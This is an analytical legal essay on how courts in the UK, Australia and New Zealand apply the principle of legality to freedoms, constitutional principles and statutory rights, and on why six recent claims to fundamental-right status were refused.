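Legal professional privilege at least entitles a client to withhold a file from an official who demands it. Freedom of speech gives its holder less. Suppose a woman is making a speech in a public park, and a man next to her bangs a drum until she gives up. If he had walked onto her land to do it, she could sue him for trespass, because her right to the land is a claim-right, which puts a duty on him to stay off. In the park he has no duty to let people hear her, so long as he breaks no other law. She has a liberty to speak, meaning only that no law forbids it, and he has a liberty to play the drum.

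Australian judges long described free speech as whatever the law does not forbid. The High Court said in 1997 that under the common law one starts "upon an assumption of freedom of speech" and then looks for the exceptions. Meagher (2019), in *Is There a Common Law 'Right' to Freedom of Speech?*, quotes the constitutional writer Dicey, who thought that free speech in England was little more than the right to say whatever "a jury, consisting of twelve shopkeepers" would tolerate. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *The common law* (2016), Justice Heydon called this a "negative theory of rights", in which people may say whatever falls within "gaps in the criminal law".

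Varuhas argues that freedom of expression and access to the courts are both liberties that judges now call rights, and that the law protects them only through interpretation. In *UNISON*, for instance, judges quashed the tribunal fees, but the ruling did not entitle people to damages merely because the fees had kept them out of the tribunal. His account needs a small qualification, because freedom of expression also affects the common law itself. In *Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers* (1993), the House of Lords held that a council cannot sue for defamation, because such actions would discourage people from criticising it.

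If a liberty is whatever the law has left alone, it is hard to see how a statute could infringe it, because a new prohibition narrows the liberty without taking away anything the law had promised. Courts could instead compare people's freedom before and after the statute, but then nearly every statute takes away some liberty. A seat belt law ends the freedom to drive without a seat belt, yet no court presumes that Parliament meant to preserve that freedom. Trespass marks out the protected interest in land, but no tort does the same for liberties, so judges have to decide for themselves which liberties matter.

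### Fourteen opened envelopes

The House of Lords had to decide in 2006 whether calling something a constitutional right lets a person sue on it. Prison officers had opened letters between a prisoner named Watkins and his lawyers, in breach of the Prison Rules. He sued for misfeasance in public office, a tort that officials commit when they abuse their powers in bad faith. According to Litigation Letter, a newsletter for litigators, officers had opened fourteen marked envelopes, and the trial judge found that three officers had acted in bad faith. The judge still dismissed the claim because Watkins, who seemed to have relished the situation, had lost no money and suffered no physical or mental injury.

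The Court of Appeal decided unanimously for Watkins, reasoning that a victim need not prove loss when officials infringe an identifiable constitutional right in bad faith. In *Watkins v Secretary of State for the Home Department and others* (2006), five judges in the House of Lords restored the old rule that the victim must prove loss. Lord Rodger thought the term "constitutional right" good enough for interpreting statutes but too imprecise to define a class of rights that people could sue on without loss. Lord Bingham inferred that Parliament meant people to seek remedies for breaches of such rights under the Human Rights Act.

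Under the decision, if an officer maliciously breaks lawful rules on reading legal letters, the prisoner cannot win damages for misfeasance without proving a loss. Yet under *Leech*, a rule that lets officers read too many of those letters is invalid because it interferes with a constitutional right.

In *Rights in The House of Lords*, a message to an academic discussion list, Stevens (2006) wondered whether the lawyers had argued the case correctly. He accepted that people have only a liberty to write to their lawyers, but thought that anyone who opens another person's letter surely commits a tort. If so, Watkins already had an ordinary claim-right over his post and did not need a constitutional one. Foster (2006), an Australian law lecturer replying to him, feared that English tort law might stop developing because the European Convention now supplied the remedy. That matters more to Australians,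 who have no federal equivalent of the Human Rights Act.

### Two prisoners and their journalists

*Simms*, where Lord Hoffmann made his statement about political cost, shows how a liberty can count even when nobody can sue on it. Ian Simms and Michael O'Brien were serving life sentences for murder. Both said they were innocent and wanted journalists to interview them and investigate their convictions. The Home Secretary's policy allowed journalists to visit prisoners only if they promised not to use the interviews professionally, which these journalists refused to do. The Court of Appeal had upheld the policy, reasoning that prisoners lose the freedom to talk to the press as part of their sentence.

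The Prison Act let the Home Secretary make rules for "the regulation and management of prisons", and the standing orders on visits, read literally, were wide enough to allow a complete ban on interviews with journalists. The House of Lords read the orders as leaving prisoners' basic rights intact, so the orders remained valid but the ban was unlawful. Nobody owed Simms or O'Brien an interview. The decision only prevented the government from using general words to stop interviews that both the prisoner and the journalist wanted.

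Lord Steyn's reasons depended on the purpose of the prisoners' speech. Journalists had helped to expose wrongful convictions before, and they could hardly do so without meeting the prisoner. He thought a prisoner who merely wanted to debate the economy with a reporter would have a much weaker case. *Simms* therefore has much in common with the cases on access to the courts, and it is less certain authority for speech unrelated to a possible injustice. Later in 1999 the Court of Appeal quashed O'Brien's conviction, but Simms's conviction stood.

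### Annoying the pilgrims

*Evans v State of New South Wales* (2008), a Federal Court of Australia case, involved speech meant mainly to persuade and perhaps to irritate. In July 2008 the Pope was coming to Sydney for World Youth Day, which can draw hundreds of thousands of young Catholics. Rachel Evans and Amber Pike belonged to the No to Pope Coalition, which opposed the Church's teaching on sexuality and contraception. They planned to hand out leaflets, condoms, and coat-hangers symbolising deaths from backyard abortions. Pike also planned to wear a giant condom costume at Central Railway Station.

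A regulation let police officers and authorised members of the state's emergency and rural fire services order people to stop conduct that caused "annoyance or inconvenience" to participants. It applied at parks, railway stations and about 600 schools and churches. Anyone who disobeyed faced a fine of up to A$5,500, according to JURIST's *Australia court declares protest annoyance law unconstitutional* (2008). The protesters had prepared stickers with slogans such as "I am gay! Is that annoying?"

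The parent Act allowed regulations on "the conduct of the public" at World Youth Day sites. The three judges who heard the case observed that these words, taken in isolation, could support a regulation ordering silence or compulsory prayer. The Act's own purposes would probably have ruled that out, but the judges relied on a separate principle, the presumption from *Potter v Minahan*, and held that Parliament had not authorised a ban on merely annoying conduct. JURIST's headline is therefore misleading. Because the judges found that the Act did not authorise this part of the regulation, they did not need to test it against the Constitution.

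The judges upheld the ban on inconvenience because they thought an officer could judge objectively whether a protester was blocking a path or drowning out an official. But they thought annoyance depended on who was listening. Some pilgrims might find the costume funny, and others might agree with the leaflets. A person told to stop might have no way of knowing whether the order was lawful, and the judges found "no intelligible boundary" that would save the ban on annoyance.

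The Federal Court also addressed a doubt about the whole method that Justice McHugh of the High Court had raised in 2001. He wrote that in such a fast-changing society, few rights are so fundamental that a legislature would be unlikely to alter them, and that the presumption was becoming "an interpretative fiction". The Federal Court gave the familiar answer that drafters know the presumption, and applied the presumption to long-established freedoms, even those one might hesitate to call fundamental. It then denied that freedom of speech is merely what statutes leave unrestricted, and quoted the legal theorist Trevor Allan's view that such liberties have "independent and intrinsic weight".

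### Preaching without a permit

In *Attorney-General (SA) v Corporation of the City of Adelaide* (2013), the High Court accepted that the common law protects free speech but ruled against two street preachers, Caleb and Samuel Corneloup. A by-law required a permit to "preach, canvass, harangue" or hand out printed matter on any road, with exceptions for a Speakers' Corner and some election activity. Both men had preached in the streets of Adelaide without the council's permission, and a magistrates' court had fined Samuel $250.

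The council had made the by-law under an old power to legislate "for the good rule and government of the area" and for its inhabitants' "convenience, comfort and safety". The District Court held that the power did not extend to a ban on preaching. The Full Court of the Supreme Court held that it did, but that the by-law breached the constitutional freedom of political communication. A majority of the High Court held that the by-law was within the power and did not breach the freedom.

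Chief Justice French said the common-law freedom does not limit what parliaments can enact, but affects, through the principle of legality, how courts read statutes, the rules made under them and the discretions they confer. Meagher points out that the by-law power did not mention speech, so French must have thought that a power to govern a city's streets necessarily implies some control over what people do in them, including preaching. French accepted the by-law as a control on the time and manner of preaching, not its content. Justice Heydon dissented, noting that the power did not expressly authorise any interference with common-law rights.

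The permit system let the council attach conditions "as it thinks fit". But Religion Clause's *Australia's top court upholds permit* (2013) quotes Justice Hayne's view that officials deciding on a permit may consider only whether the preaching would be likely to cause "unacceptable obstruction of the road", a limit that does not appear in the by-law's text. On his reading, a council that refused a permit because it disliked the sermon would be acting unlawfully, so the preachers have some protection even though the by-law survived. The Federal Court drew the same distinction in *Evans* between a blocked pavement, which officials may deal with, and a listener's irritation at an opinion, which they may not.

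### Is there a right to free speech at all?

Robert French's views on this changed considerably. In 1998, as a Federal Court judge, he heard a case about "The Art of Shoplifting", a student newspaper article that the censors had refused to classify. He wrote that the common law does not support freedom of expression strongly enough to give it "the status of a 'right'". Ten years later he was one of the three judges in *Evans*. As Chief Justice in *Tajjour v New South Wales* (2014), he wrote that free speech on public affairs is more than an instance of the general freedom to do whatever the law does not forbid.

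Meagher agrees that the law has moved but thinks judges have not yet defined free speech adequately. It needed no definition when it was merely whatever the law left unrestricted, but now that it can narrow a statute, his worry about notice returns, because drafters need to know what the freedom covers. He calls the definitions offered so far "platitudinal and case-specific at best".

The difficulty is smaller for political speech, because the High Court has spent years defining it for the constitutional freedom. The Court's broad definition includes insults and false or emotional claims. Parliament has much less guidance on speech outside politics. Heydon said that the common-law freedom is significantly wider than the constitutional one, but he did not say how much wider. A majority in the shoplifting case held that the article was not constitutionally protected.

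Treaties are one possible source of a definition. Lord Goff said in 1988 that he saw no inconsistency between English law and the Convention's guarantee of free expression, and French wrote something similar in 1998 about the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Justice Bell of the Supreme Court of Victoria later suggested that courts should treat every right in the Covenant as fundamental under the presumption. But treaty rights come with a proportionality test, which allows a restriction only if it goes no further than its aim requires. Meagher thinks bringing that test into the common law would be a mistake, though he suspects it may happen anyway. Bell cited *Evans* as a case where judges already used proportionality. Meagher disagrees, and the judgment supports him, because the judges decided what the power covered and did not weigh the regulation's benefits against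 its disadvantages.

Meagher would prefer the High Court to work out an Australian conception. John Doyle, whom he quotes, offers a simpler answer: "common law rights" is "a very loose legal category", and the looseness does no harm as long as lawyers recognise it. On this view free speech can trigger the presumption without being a right in the strict sense, just as legal professional privilege does. This answers the objection about the word "right", but it does not help a drafter who wants to know whether the presumption covers advice on shoplifting. The drafter might also struggle to say exactly when a refinery becomes a nuisance, however, and nobody takes land off the list of fundamental rights for that reason. Perhaps Meagher's argument better supports applying the presumption more cautiously at the edges than excluding free speech from it.

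### Principles that belong to nobody

The presumption has always covered more than rights. The passage from Maxwell that Justice O'Connor quoted in 1908 mentions overthrowing "fundamental principles" separately from infringing rights, and Chen uses "fundamental common law protections" to cover both.

The principle in *R v Home Secretary, Ex p Pierson* (1997) was that nobody should increase a lawful punishment after it has been imposed. Pierson had murdered his parents and received life sentences. The Home Secretary, who then set the minimum term that such prisoners served as punishment, chose 20 years, more than the judges had recommended. He later accepted that he had thought the crime worse than it was, but he did not reduce the term. Pierson argued that keeping the same term for a less serious crime in effect increased his punishment.

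The statute gave the Home Secretary a discretion to release life prisoners. The House of Lords quashed his decision by three to two. Lord Steyn said that Parliament "does not legislate in a vacuum" but for a liberal democracy founded on the principles of the common law, so a power in general terms would not normally authorise a departure from them. Lord Hope also relied on the principle, while Lord Goff decided for Pierson on narrower grounds. In dissent, Lord Browne-Wilkinson agreed that the presumption protects basic principles as well as rights, but he could not find an established principle that prevented this increase. So only two of the five judges clearly adopted the principle for which lawyers usually cite the case, although more of them accepted that the presumption protects principles as well as rights.

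The High Court of Australia protected a related principle in *Lacey v Attorney-General* (2011). Queensland's Criminal Code let the Attorney-General appeal against a sentence and gave the appeal court an "unfettered discretion" to vary it. The majority held that the court could increase a sentence only after finding that the trial judge had made an error, although an ordinary reader would probably not have read that condition into the word "unfettered".

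Both principles still benefit an identifiable prisoner, so one could redescribe them as immunities from heavier punishment. It is harder to redescribe the government's accountability to Parliament as an individual's right. The UK Supreme Court protected that accountability in *Cherry* and *Miller*, which it decided together in 2019. In August that year the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, advised the Queen to suspend Parliament. The suspension would have taken up five of the eight weeks between the end of the summer recess and 31 October, when the UK was due to leave the European Union. Joanna Cherry, an MP, and Gina Miller, a businesswoman, did not claim that the government had taken anything from them personally.

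All eleven judges held that the advice was unlawful. The power to suspend Parliament is a prerogative power, which the Crown holds without any statute, so the judges had to find its limits in constitutional principle. They held that a suspension is unlawful if, without reasonable justification, it prevents Parliament from doing its work, including holding ministers to account. Preparing for a new session usually takes less than a week, and the government gave no good reason for suspending Parliament for five weeks. The judges drew on *UNISON* in limiting the power by its effect on a constitutional principle.

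*Cherry* is not strictly an example of the principle of legality because, as with the union ban at GCHQ, there was no Act to interpret. But it shows that judges will enforce a principle that is not any individual's right, and they would probably read a statutory power to suspend Parliament in the same way. They had already done something similar with a statute in a 2015 freedom of information case, also called *Evans*, relying on the principle that ministers may not set aside a court's decision.

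Justices Gageler and Keane made the broadest Australian statement on this question in the first *Lee* case, when they extended the presumption to "systemic values". They wrote that it is not confined to rights that are "hard-edged", long established or enforceable at common law, but they gave it little force against a statute that is meant to alter what it protects. Because the presumption gives weaker protection on this approach, a judge who takes it can apply the presumption to more rights and values.

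### Should the list extend this far?

The best argument for extending the principle of legality to freedoms and constitutional principles is that the ability to sue is a poor measure of importance. If judges protected only claim-rights, Parliament would need clear words to let a constable cross a farmer's field, but not to let a minister ban political protest across a city. Some interests also have no natural claimant. A long suspension of Parliament, for example, harms everybody a little but gives nobody a claim in tort. There is also a practical reason. *Public Law for Everyone* notes that some leading British political parties are contemplating removing human rights legislation, in which case people would have to rely much more on constitutional principles developed by judges.

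One objection is that a principle is harder to apply than to state. Everyone agrees that ministers should answer to Parliament, but they disagree about how often, and a drafter cannot allow for a disagreement that has not yet reached a court. The range of candidates is also wide. Chen counted 33 cases in which the High Court under Chief Justice French discussed the presumption. Besides liberty and free speech, they involved compensation for road accidents and the right of parties to make submissions about civil penalties. If so many things can count, a judge who dislikes a statute can usually find one that it affects.

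This objection is stronger near the edges of a principle than near its centre. A court can tell that five weeks without parliamentary scrutiny, for no good reason, is too long even if it does not know how much scrutiny is enough, and an order to stop annoying people covers speech on almost any definition. Lord Browne-Wilkinson's dissent in *Pierson* illustrates the difficulty better, because the judges there disagreed about whether the principle existed in the form the prisoner needed.

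New Zealand's judges have used the Treaty of Waitangi, which the Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840, to interpret statutes that do not mention it. They have done so although the Privy Council held in 1941 that nobody can enforce the Treaty in court unless a statute gives effect to it. In *Huakina Development Trust v Waikato Valley Authority* (1987), a dairy farmer wanted permission to discharge waste into a stream, and the High Court relied on the Treaty in holding that the authorities could consider Māori spiritual concerns about the water. Many statutes now refer to the Treaty's "principles", which the courts have developed since the 1980s and which include a duty on both sides to act reasonably and in good faith.

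The Supreme Court of New Zealand came closer to the principle of legality in *Trans-Tasman Resources v Taranaki-Whanganui Conservation Board* (2021), about a plan to mine iron sand from the seabed. It said that judges should not read an Act as limiting officials' ability to respect Treaty principles unless Parliament made that intention quite clear. The Act had its own section on the Treaty, so the remark does not settle how strongly the presumption applies when an Act does not mention the Treaty. The presumption does not give anyone a right to sue, but it stops general words from removing a protection that Parliament may not have considered, as it did for free speech in *Evans*.

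The content of these principles is still in dispute. The Treaty's Māori and English texts differ, most seriously on how much authority the chiefs gave up, and no statute lists the principles in full. In 2025 New Zealand's Parliament voted 112 to 11 against a bill that would have defined them.

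## Why have courts refused the vote, citizenship and privacy?

Judges protect some freedoms that nobody can sue on and some principles that belong to nobody in particular, but they don't accept every claim. Between 2006 and 2026, English judges and the UK's highest court rejected six claims that partly show where the limits lie. These included claims to the vote and to a child's citizenship, which most people would rank well above a farmer's right to keep a constable off his field.

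Judges who refuse to recognise a right as fundamental often add that the statute was clear anyway. That makes it hard to tell how much the refusal affected the outcome, and in the earliest of the six cases it probably mattered very little.

### Stopped near an arms fair

On 9 September 2003 Kevin Gillan, a PhD student, was cycling to a protest against an arms fair in east London when two police officers stopped him. They searched him and his rucksack, found nothing incriminating, and let him go after about twenty minutes. Another officer searched Pennie Quinton, a journalist who had come to film the protest, although she showed her press passes. The police relied on the Terrorism Act 2000, which let a senior officer authorise searches across an area for up to 28 days if he considered it "expedient for the prevention of acts of terrorism". Constables there could then search people without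 suspecting them of anything.

The case reached the House of Lords as *R (Gillan) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis and Another* (2006). Lord Bingham began with the old tradition that the police do not stop people in the street unless they reasonably suspect them of an offence, which he said had "almost become a constitutional principle". But he refused to read "expedient" as something close to "necessary", as Gillan's lawyers wanted. He thought it debatable whether the Act infringed a fundamental right at all, and said that even if it did, it did so in detailed and specific provisions, not in general words.

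He had good reason for that view. The Act let constables search "whether or not" they had grounds for suspicion, let an authorisation cover a whole police area, and required the Home Secretary to confirm it within 48 hours. Parliament had evidently considered searches without suspicion. A judge who accepted that the tradition fully engaged the principle of legality would probably have reached the same result, so *Gillan* is weak authority for excluding it from the list of fundamental rights.

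The searches also raised the Convention right to respect for private life. A case note, *Gillan, Regina (on the Application of) v Commissioner of Police*, quotes the view that an ordinary superficial search, like those air passengers accept without complaint, is hardly serious enough to engage that right. The comparison is not very convincing, because passengers choose to fly. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the comparison in 2010 and held that the powers breached the Convention, as the UKSC Blog reported in *European Court of Human Rights finds against the Government in Gillan case*. Parliament then replaced the powers. Under the new section, a senior officer must reasonably consider the authorisation *necessary*, which is roughly what Gillan's lawyers had asked the House of Lords to read into the old section.

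English judges have been cautious about privacy more generally. In *Wainwright v Home Office* (2003), about a mother and son strip-searched on a prison visit, the House of Lords declined to create a general right to sue for invasion of privacy. Lord Hoffmann thought privacy was a value behind particular legal rules, not a rule in itself. The decision does not prevent privacy from triggering the principle of legality, since free speech does so without a right to sue. But it leaves judges with no settled account of what a right to privacy would cover.

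Judges protect privacy more readily when the claim also rests on an older legal principle. *Privacy International v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2021) concerned warrants that let the intelligence services interfere with property, including computers and phones. The court held that the principle of legality applies to general warrants, which do not identify a particular target, because UK law rejects such warrants as a basic principle. General words in the Intelligence Services Act therefore did not authorise them. The privacy interest was much the same as Gillan's, and arguably greater, but here the lawyers could also cite the eighteenth-century cases about the King's messengers.

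### Prisoners and the independence referendum

For the 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish Parliament adopted the voting rules for local elections, which exclude convicted prisoners, and extended the vote to 16- and 17-year-olds. Leslie Moohan and Andrew Gillon, who were in prison for very serious offences, challenged the exclusion. They argued, among other things, that the common law had come to recognise a right of universal and equal suffrage, which legislators could limit only proportionately.

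The UK Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *Moohan and another v The Lord Advocate* (2014) by five to two, with the judges divided over the European Convention. On the common law, Lord Hodge accepted that voting is "a basic or constitutional right" but denied that it was a common-law right. The King's writ had created the early franchise, fifteenth-century statutes had regulated it, and Parliament had made every extension since 1832. He thought courts should not develop the common law to supplement or override those statutes, and a common-law right of universal suffrage would contradict the 1983 Act that bars prisoners from voting. Lady Hale thought it would be "wonderful" if the common law had recognised such a right, but it never had. In her view, it made no more sense to say that prisoners had a common-law right to vote than to say that women did.

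English judges usually treat "constitutional right" and "fundamental common-law right" as synonyms. Lord Hodge distinguished them, so on his account the vote is a constitutional right but lacks the legal effect that normally comes with that label.

The public lawyer Mark Elliott criticised *Moohan* (2014) for leaving common-law rights "set in aspic". People use rights to judge whether legislation is legitimate, so he saw no reason why legislation on a subject should stop a right from emerging. He contrasted *Moohan* with *Osborn*, a parole case in which Lord Reed had described the common law as still developing. Lord Kerr, dissenting in *Moohan*, thought it at least arguable that the common law could evolve alongside statute and had come to forbid denying the vote to all prisoners.

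The history is also less one-sided than Lord Hodge's summary. In *Ashby v White* (1703), an Aylesbury voter sued the officials who had refused his vote, and won in the House of Lords. Chief Justice Holt, whose view prevailed there, described the old county vote as attached to a man's freehold land, in the language of common-law property. On that view, Parliament restricted the county franchise before it extended it. But this does not help Moohan much, because the right Holt described belonged only to some landowners, and Lady Hale's point that the common law never knew universal suffrage still stands.

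The claim was unusual for the principle of legality because the Scottish Act plainly excluded prisoners, which left the court nothing to interpret. The two men wanted the judges to strike the Act down, which they can do to a Scottish Act but not to one from Westminster. If an Act instead let a minister make regulations "for the conduct of elections", and he used that power to take the vote from everybody who owed council tax, those voters would be asking a court to defend the franchise that Parliament had enacted, not to enlarge it. Lord Hodge's reasons do not deal with that case, and it would be hard to argue that they allow the regulations.

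Lord Hodge did not, however, exclude the possibility that, if a parliamentary majority abusively tried to entrench its power by cutting down the franchise, the common law could declare the legislation unlawful. It would be odd if the common law could do that but could not presume that general words in a statute were not meant to restrict the right to vote.

### Evidence for an American trial

The United States was investigating a group of terrorists in Syria who had taken part in murdering American and British citizens, and it asked the UK for evidence. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020), the Home Secretary asked for an assurance that prosecutors would not use the material in a case that could lead to the death penalty. The United States would not give a full assurance, and he agreed to help anyway. Maha Elgizouli, the mother of one of the suspects, challenged his decision in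 a claim that involved hardly any statute.

She won, but on a narrow ground. Much of the material was personal data, and the judges held that the Data Protection Act 2018 required a "conscious, contemporaneous consideration" of its conditions, a phrase quoted in the case note *Elgizouli v Secretary of State for The Home Department*. The Home Secretary had not considered the Act at all.

Only Lord Kerr accepted her larger argument, that the common law forbids ministers to help a foreign prosecution that could end in an execution. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2020) records that he relied on six factors, including the Bill of Rights of 1689 and contemporary British values, and stressed that successive governments had steadfastly opposed the death penalty. Lord Reed, Lord Carnwath and Lord Hodge held that the common law recognises no right to life that could stop the Home Secretary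 from giving information to another country. Lord Carnwath found no established principle to that effect in domestic law or in the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Government acted unlawfully in assisting USA to prosecute IS fighter* (2020) reports that Lord Carnwath thought it difficult to reconcile an absolute common-law ban with Parliament's own scheme for transferring data. It also reports Lord Reed's view that courts should review decisions on which a life may depend with the "most anxious scrutiny", even when the minister's power comes from the prerogative.

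In *UNISON*, a real risk of keeping people out of the tribunals was enough to make the fees unlawful. In this case, the Home Secretary's decision created a risk that a man would die, which is worse than losing a hearing about unpaid wages. If the test is a real risk to something fundamental, it is hard to see why only the challenge in *UNISON* succeeded.

The better explanation for the different results in *UNISON* and *Elgizouli* is that in *UNISON* the government itself shut people out, whereas in *Elgizouli* an American court would have to convict the man and sentence him. The common law has mostly protected life by forbidding people to kill. This distinction has limits, because Convention law already stops the UK from extraditing people to face execution, even though another state would carry it out. Lord Reed also had centuries of authority on access to the courts, but this explains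 the difference less well. No earlier case had dealt with employment tribunal fees, and at the same level of generality the law's protection of life is at least as old.

The question no longer had practical importance for her son, because the United States gave the assurance in August 2020 and he later received a life sentence.

### A child's fee and a councillor's vote

A girl known in court as O was born in the UK in 2007 and had always lived there. Under the British Nationality Act 1981, a child born in the UK who spends her first ten years there is entitled to register as a citizen. O qualified, but the Home Office fee was £973 when she applied, and her mother, who lived on state benefits, could not pay it. By the time of the appeal the fee was £1,012, of which about £372 covered the cost of handling the application.

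In *R (O) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2022), O's lawyers relied on *UNISON*. They argued that a minister could not use a power to set fees to put the right Parliament had given children like O, to register as British citizens, out of their reach. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Hodge held that the right to register was statutory and not a fundamental right at common law. He also relied on the Immigration Act 2014, which lets the Home Secretary take account of the benefit to the applicant and the cost of running other parts of the immigration system when setting fees. He concluded that Parliament must have expected fees above the cost of the service, and that whether children should pay them was a political question.

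The Act clearly allows fees that make a profit. It is much less clear that it allows fees that keep a child from becoming a citizen at all. Laws J relied on the same distinction in *Witham* when he held that a power to charge litigants did not include a power to exclude poor ones. Lord Hodge did not need to consider it, because he had already held that no fundamental right was involved, and that first step settled the case. In 2022 the government introduced a waiver for children who cannot afford the fee.

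Citizenship has a forerunner in the common law. Judges decided in *Calvin's Case* (1608) that anyone born within the King's territory was his subject, whoever their parents were, and for centuries a child like O would have needed no registration. Parliament ended that rule for births from 1983 and gave children the ten-year route in the same Act. O's right came from statute, but partly because statute had removed a better one. The government would reply that Parliament removed it in the clearest terms, and that a presumption about unclear words cannot bring it back.

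In 2025 the UK Supreme Court considered whether a council could stop some of its councillors from voting on a planning application in the London borough of Tower Hamlets. According to Public Law for Everyone's *The principle of legality and heightened-scrutiny rationality review* (2025), five members of a committee discussed the application and deferred it. Only three of them were present when it came back, and the council's standing orders barred councillors who had missed the earlier discussion from voting. The three approved it by two votes to one. The Spitalfields Historic Building Trust, which opposed the scheme, argued that the council's general power to make standing orders for its "proceedings" did not allow it to stop elected councillors from voting.

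Lord Sales, giving the only judgment, held that it did. He described councillors' voting as an entitlement within the statutory scheme, "not an established right recognised by the common law outside" it. But he thought the democratic principle behind it important enough for heightened scrutiny, a stricter review of whether the council had acted rationally. The Trust had conceded that the rule would survive such scrutiny. The rule had a sensible reason, since members who had missed the first meeting had not heard what the applicant said there.

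Elliott criticises the reasoning, but not necessarily the result. Earlier in the same judgment, Lord Sales had acknowledged that the common law of corporations included the entitlement to vote before Parliament legislated for councils. If so, its source is not purely statutory. Elliott also doubts that the source should matter, because a right that begins in a statute may become so important that the common law recognises it too. Lord Sales took the opposite view, relying on a remark in *Moohan*, a case about prisoners voting in a referendum, and applying it to committee meetings.

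### The billionaire's nephew

The sixth claimant, Ismailov, had a right that appears on all five Australian lists. He is the nephew of an Uzbek-Russian billionaire with alleged ties to Vladimir Putin. The UK government imposed severe economic sanctions on Ismailov because of this family relationship, without suggesting he had done anything wrong. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 allows sanctions on people "associated with" a primary target and lets ministers define the phrase. Their regulations extended it to immediate family members, including nieces and nephews.

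Ismailov argued that penalising an accident of birth was arbitrary and that general words could not authorise it. Public Law for Everyone's *Ismailov v Foreign Secretary* (2026) reports that Mr Justice Saini rejected this for two reasons. He thought the only rights that could bring the principle of legality into play were the Convention rights to family life and possessions. In any case, Parliament had "squarely confronted" the possibility of sanctions based on association alone.

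The first reason is very hard to defend. Property is among the oldest interests that the presumption protects. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court relied on the principle of legality to quash orders freezing the assets of terrorism suspects, because a general power in the United Nations Act 1946 did not clearly authorise such severe measures. Elliott points out that Convention rights do not need the presumption, since the Human Rights Act has its own rule of interpretation.

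The second reason is stronger, because the 1946 Act contained nothing specific about freezing assets and much of the 2018 Act is about sanctions. Elliott replies that Parliament confronted the idea of association but did not define its limits. A business partner is associated with an oligarch in a way that a nephew who never sees him is not. The Act's words are vague about how far association extends, and courts ordinarily apply the presumption to vague words. But the Act required ministers to define the term, and a court that corrected their definition would need a principle for deciding which relatives are too distant.

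Saini relied on two lectures about the principle of legality, one by Lord Sales and one by Lord Justice Singh. Elliott thinks the lectures contradict each other, because Lord Sales looks for a principle that Parliament itself can be taken to have accepted and Lord Justice Singh does not. The two judges had been opposing counsel in *Gillan* twenty years earlier, when Rabinder Singh appeared for the student and Philip Sales for the Home Secretary.

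### Four reasons that do not quite fit together

Judges gave four main reasons for the refusals. In the table, "part" marks a reason that a judge raised only as a doubt or did not develop.

| Case | Right or principle claimed | It comes from statute | No precedent at common law | Parliament has dealt with the matter | No international norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gillan* (2006) | Freedom from searches without suspicion | – | part | yes | – |
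| *Moohan* (2014) | Universal suffrage | yes | yes | yes | – |
| *Elgizouli* (2020) | No help for a trial that could end in execution | – | yes | yes | yes |
| *R (O)* (2022) | A child's registration as a citizen | yes | part | yes | – |
| *Spitalfields* (2025) | A councillor's vote | yes | part | yes | – |
| *Ismailov* (2026) | Freedom from sanctions based only on family ties | – | part | yes | – |

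Parliament had legislated on the matter in all six cases, but that may not explain the refusals. It had also legislated on listening devices in *Coco* and community treatment in *PJ*, and the claimants won both. In *PJ* the detail of the Mental Health Act even counted in the patient's favour. The presumption applies only when a statute affects a right, so a right cannot cease to be fundamental merely because there is a statute about it. Legislation usually matters at the second step. In *Moohan* it has some relevance at the first, because a court that creates a new right in a heavily legislated field may contradict the legislation. That concern does not apply to a right as old as property.

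Whether a right counts as statutory in origin depends a good deal on how a judge describes the claim. Parliament created employment tribunals and the Parole Board, yet the claimants in *UNISON* and *Osborn* succeeded because Lord Reed described their interests as access to justice and a fair hearing. If he had described the interest in *UNISON* as a right to an employment tribunal, he could have called it statutory. Lord Sales could likewise have described the councillors' interest as local democracy from the start, but he did so only when he came to heightened scrutiny.

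Lack of precedent has some merit as a reason for refusing a right, given Meagher's concern about notice. Nobody drafting a law before 2020 could have known of a principle that Lord Kerr was proposing for the first time. But every right on the list once lacked a precedent. The High Court of Australia extended the reach of legal professional privilege less than a year after refusing to do so, and Australian law did not recognise native title until 1992. If judges had applied this reason strictly, the list would have stopped growing long ago.

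Courts have counted the lack of an international norm against claimants, as in Mrs Elgizouli's case, but have given little weight to a norm that supports them. Moohan could rely on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees the vote by universal suffrage. The United Nations committee that supervises the Covenant had applied that article to referendums on self-determination. Lord Hodge answered that a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament incorporates it. That is the orthodox view, and he accepted that judges may take treaties into account in developing the common law where they are free to do so.

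The results are easier to explain by what the claimants wanted. Moohan wanted the judges to strike down a clear Act, and Mrs Elgizouli wanted a flat ban on a kind of cooperation between states. Judges are understandably slower to do those things than to stop a prison governor from opening letters. This does not explain *R (O)* or *Ismailov*, where the claimants asked only for a limit on a minister's regulations. Those two refusals are the hardest to reconcile with the cases in which courts recognised a fundamental right.

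### Should a right that Parliament made ever count?

Australian judges have discussed statutory rights more openly. *Buck v Comcare* (1996) concerned a worker's right to compensation for injury. Justice Finn of the Federal Court accepted that this was not a traditional common-law right, but thought that courts should still favour the reading that protects it where Parliament's intention is in doubt. To protect only common-law rights, he said, "is to ignore that we live in an age of statutes", when it is mostly legislation that secures the basic amenities of life.

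Later courts have followed Finn. In *Australian Postal Corporation v Sinnaiah* (2013), three Federal Court judges considered a rule that suspended a worker's compensation if he failed to take part in rehabilitation. They declined to read it as suspending payments for all his injuries when he had missed the programme for only one. In *Anglican Care v NSW Nurses and Midwives' Association* (2015), two of the three judges used Finn's approach to preserve workers' right to build up leave while receiving compensation.

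Chen, who collected these cases in a 2019 article, argues that on balance courts should not extend the principle of legality to statutory rights. His main concern is notice, because the statute book may contain thousands of rights and a drafter cannot tell which of them a court will later call "significant" or "valuable". He cites *Vikpro v Wyuna Court* (2016), in which the Chief Justice of Queensland said, without explaining why, that a tenant's right to resist paying land tax was not significant enough. Chen does not think the extension would threaten parliamentary sovereignty, because Parliament could still remove any right in clear words.

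He also doubts that the extension would achieve much. Courts already presume that a later Act does not repeal an earlier one by implication unless the two cannot be reconciled, a test nearly as demanding as the one in *Coco*. He objects that in cases like *Sinnaiah* the right and its limit are in the same Act, so Parliament never gave the worker an unlimited right for the presumption to protect.

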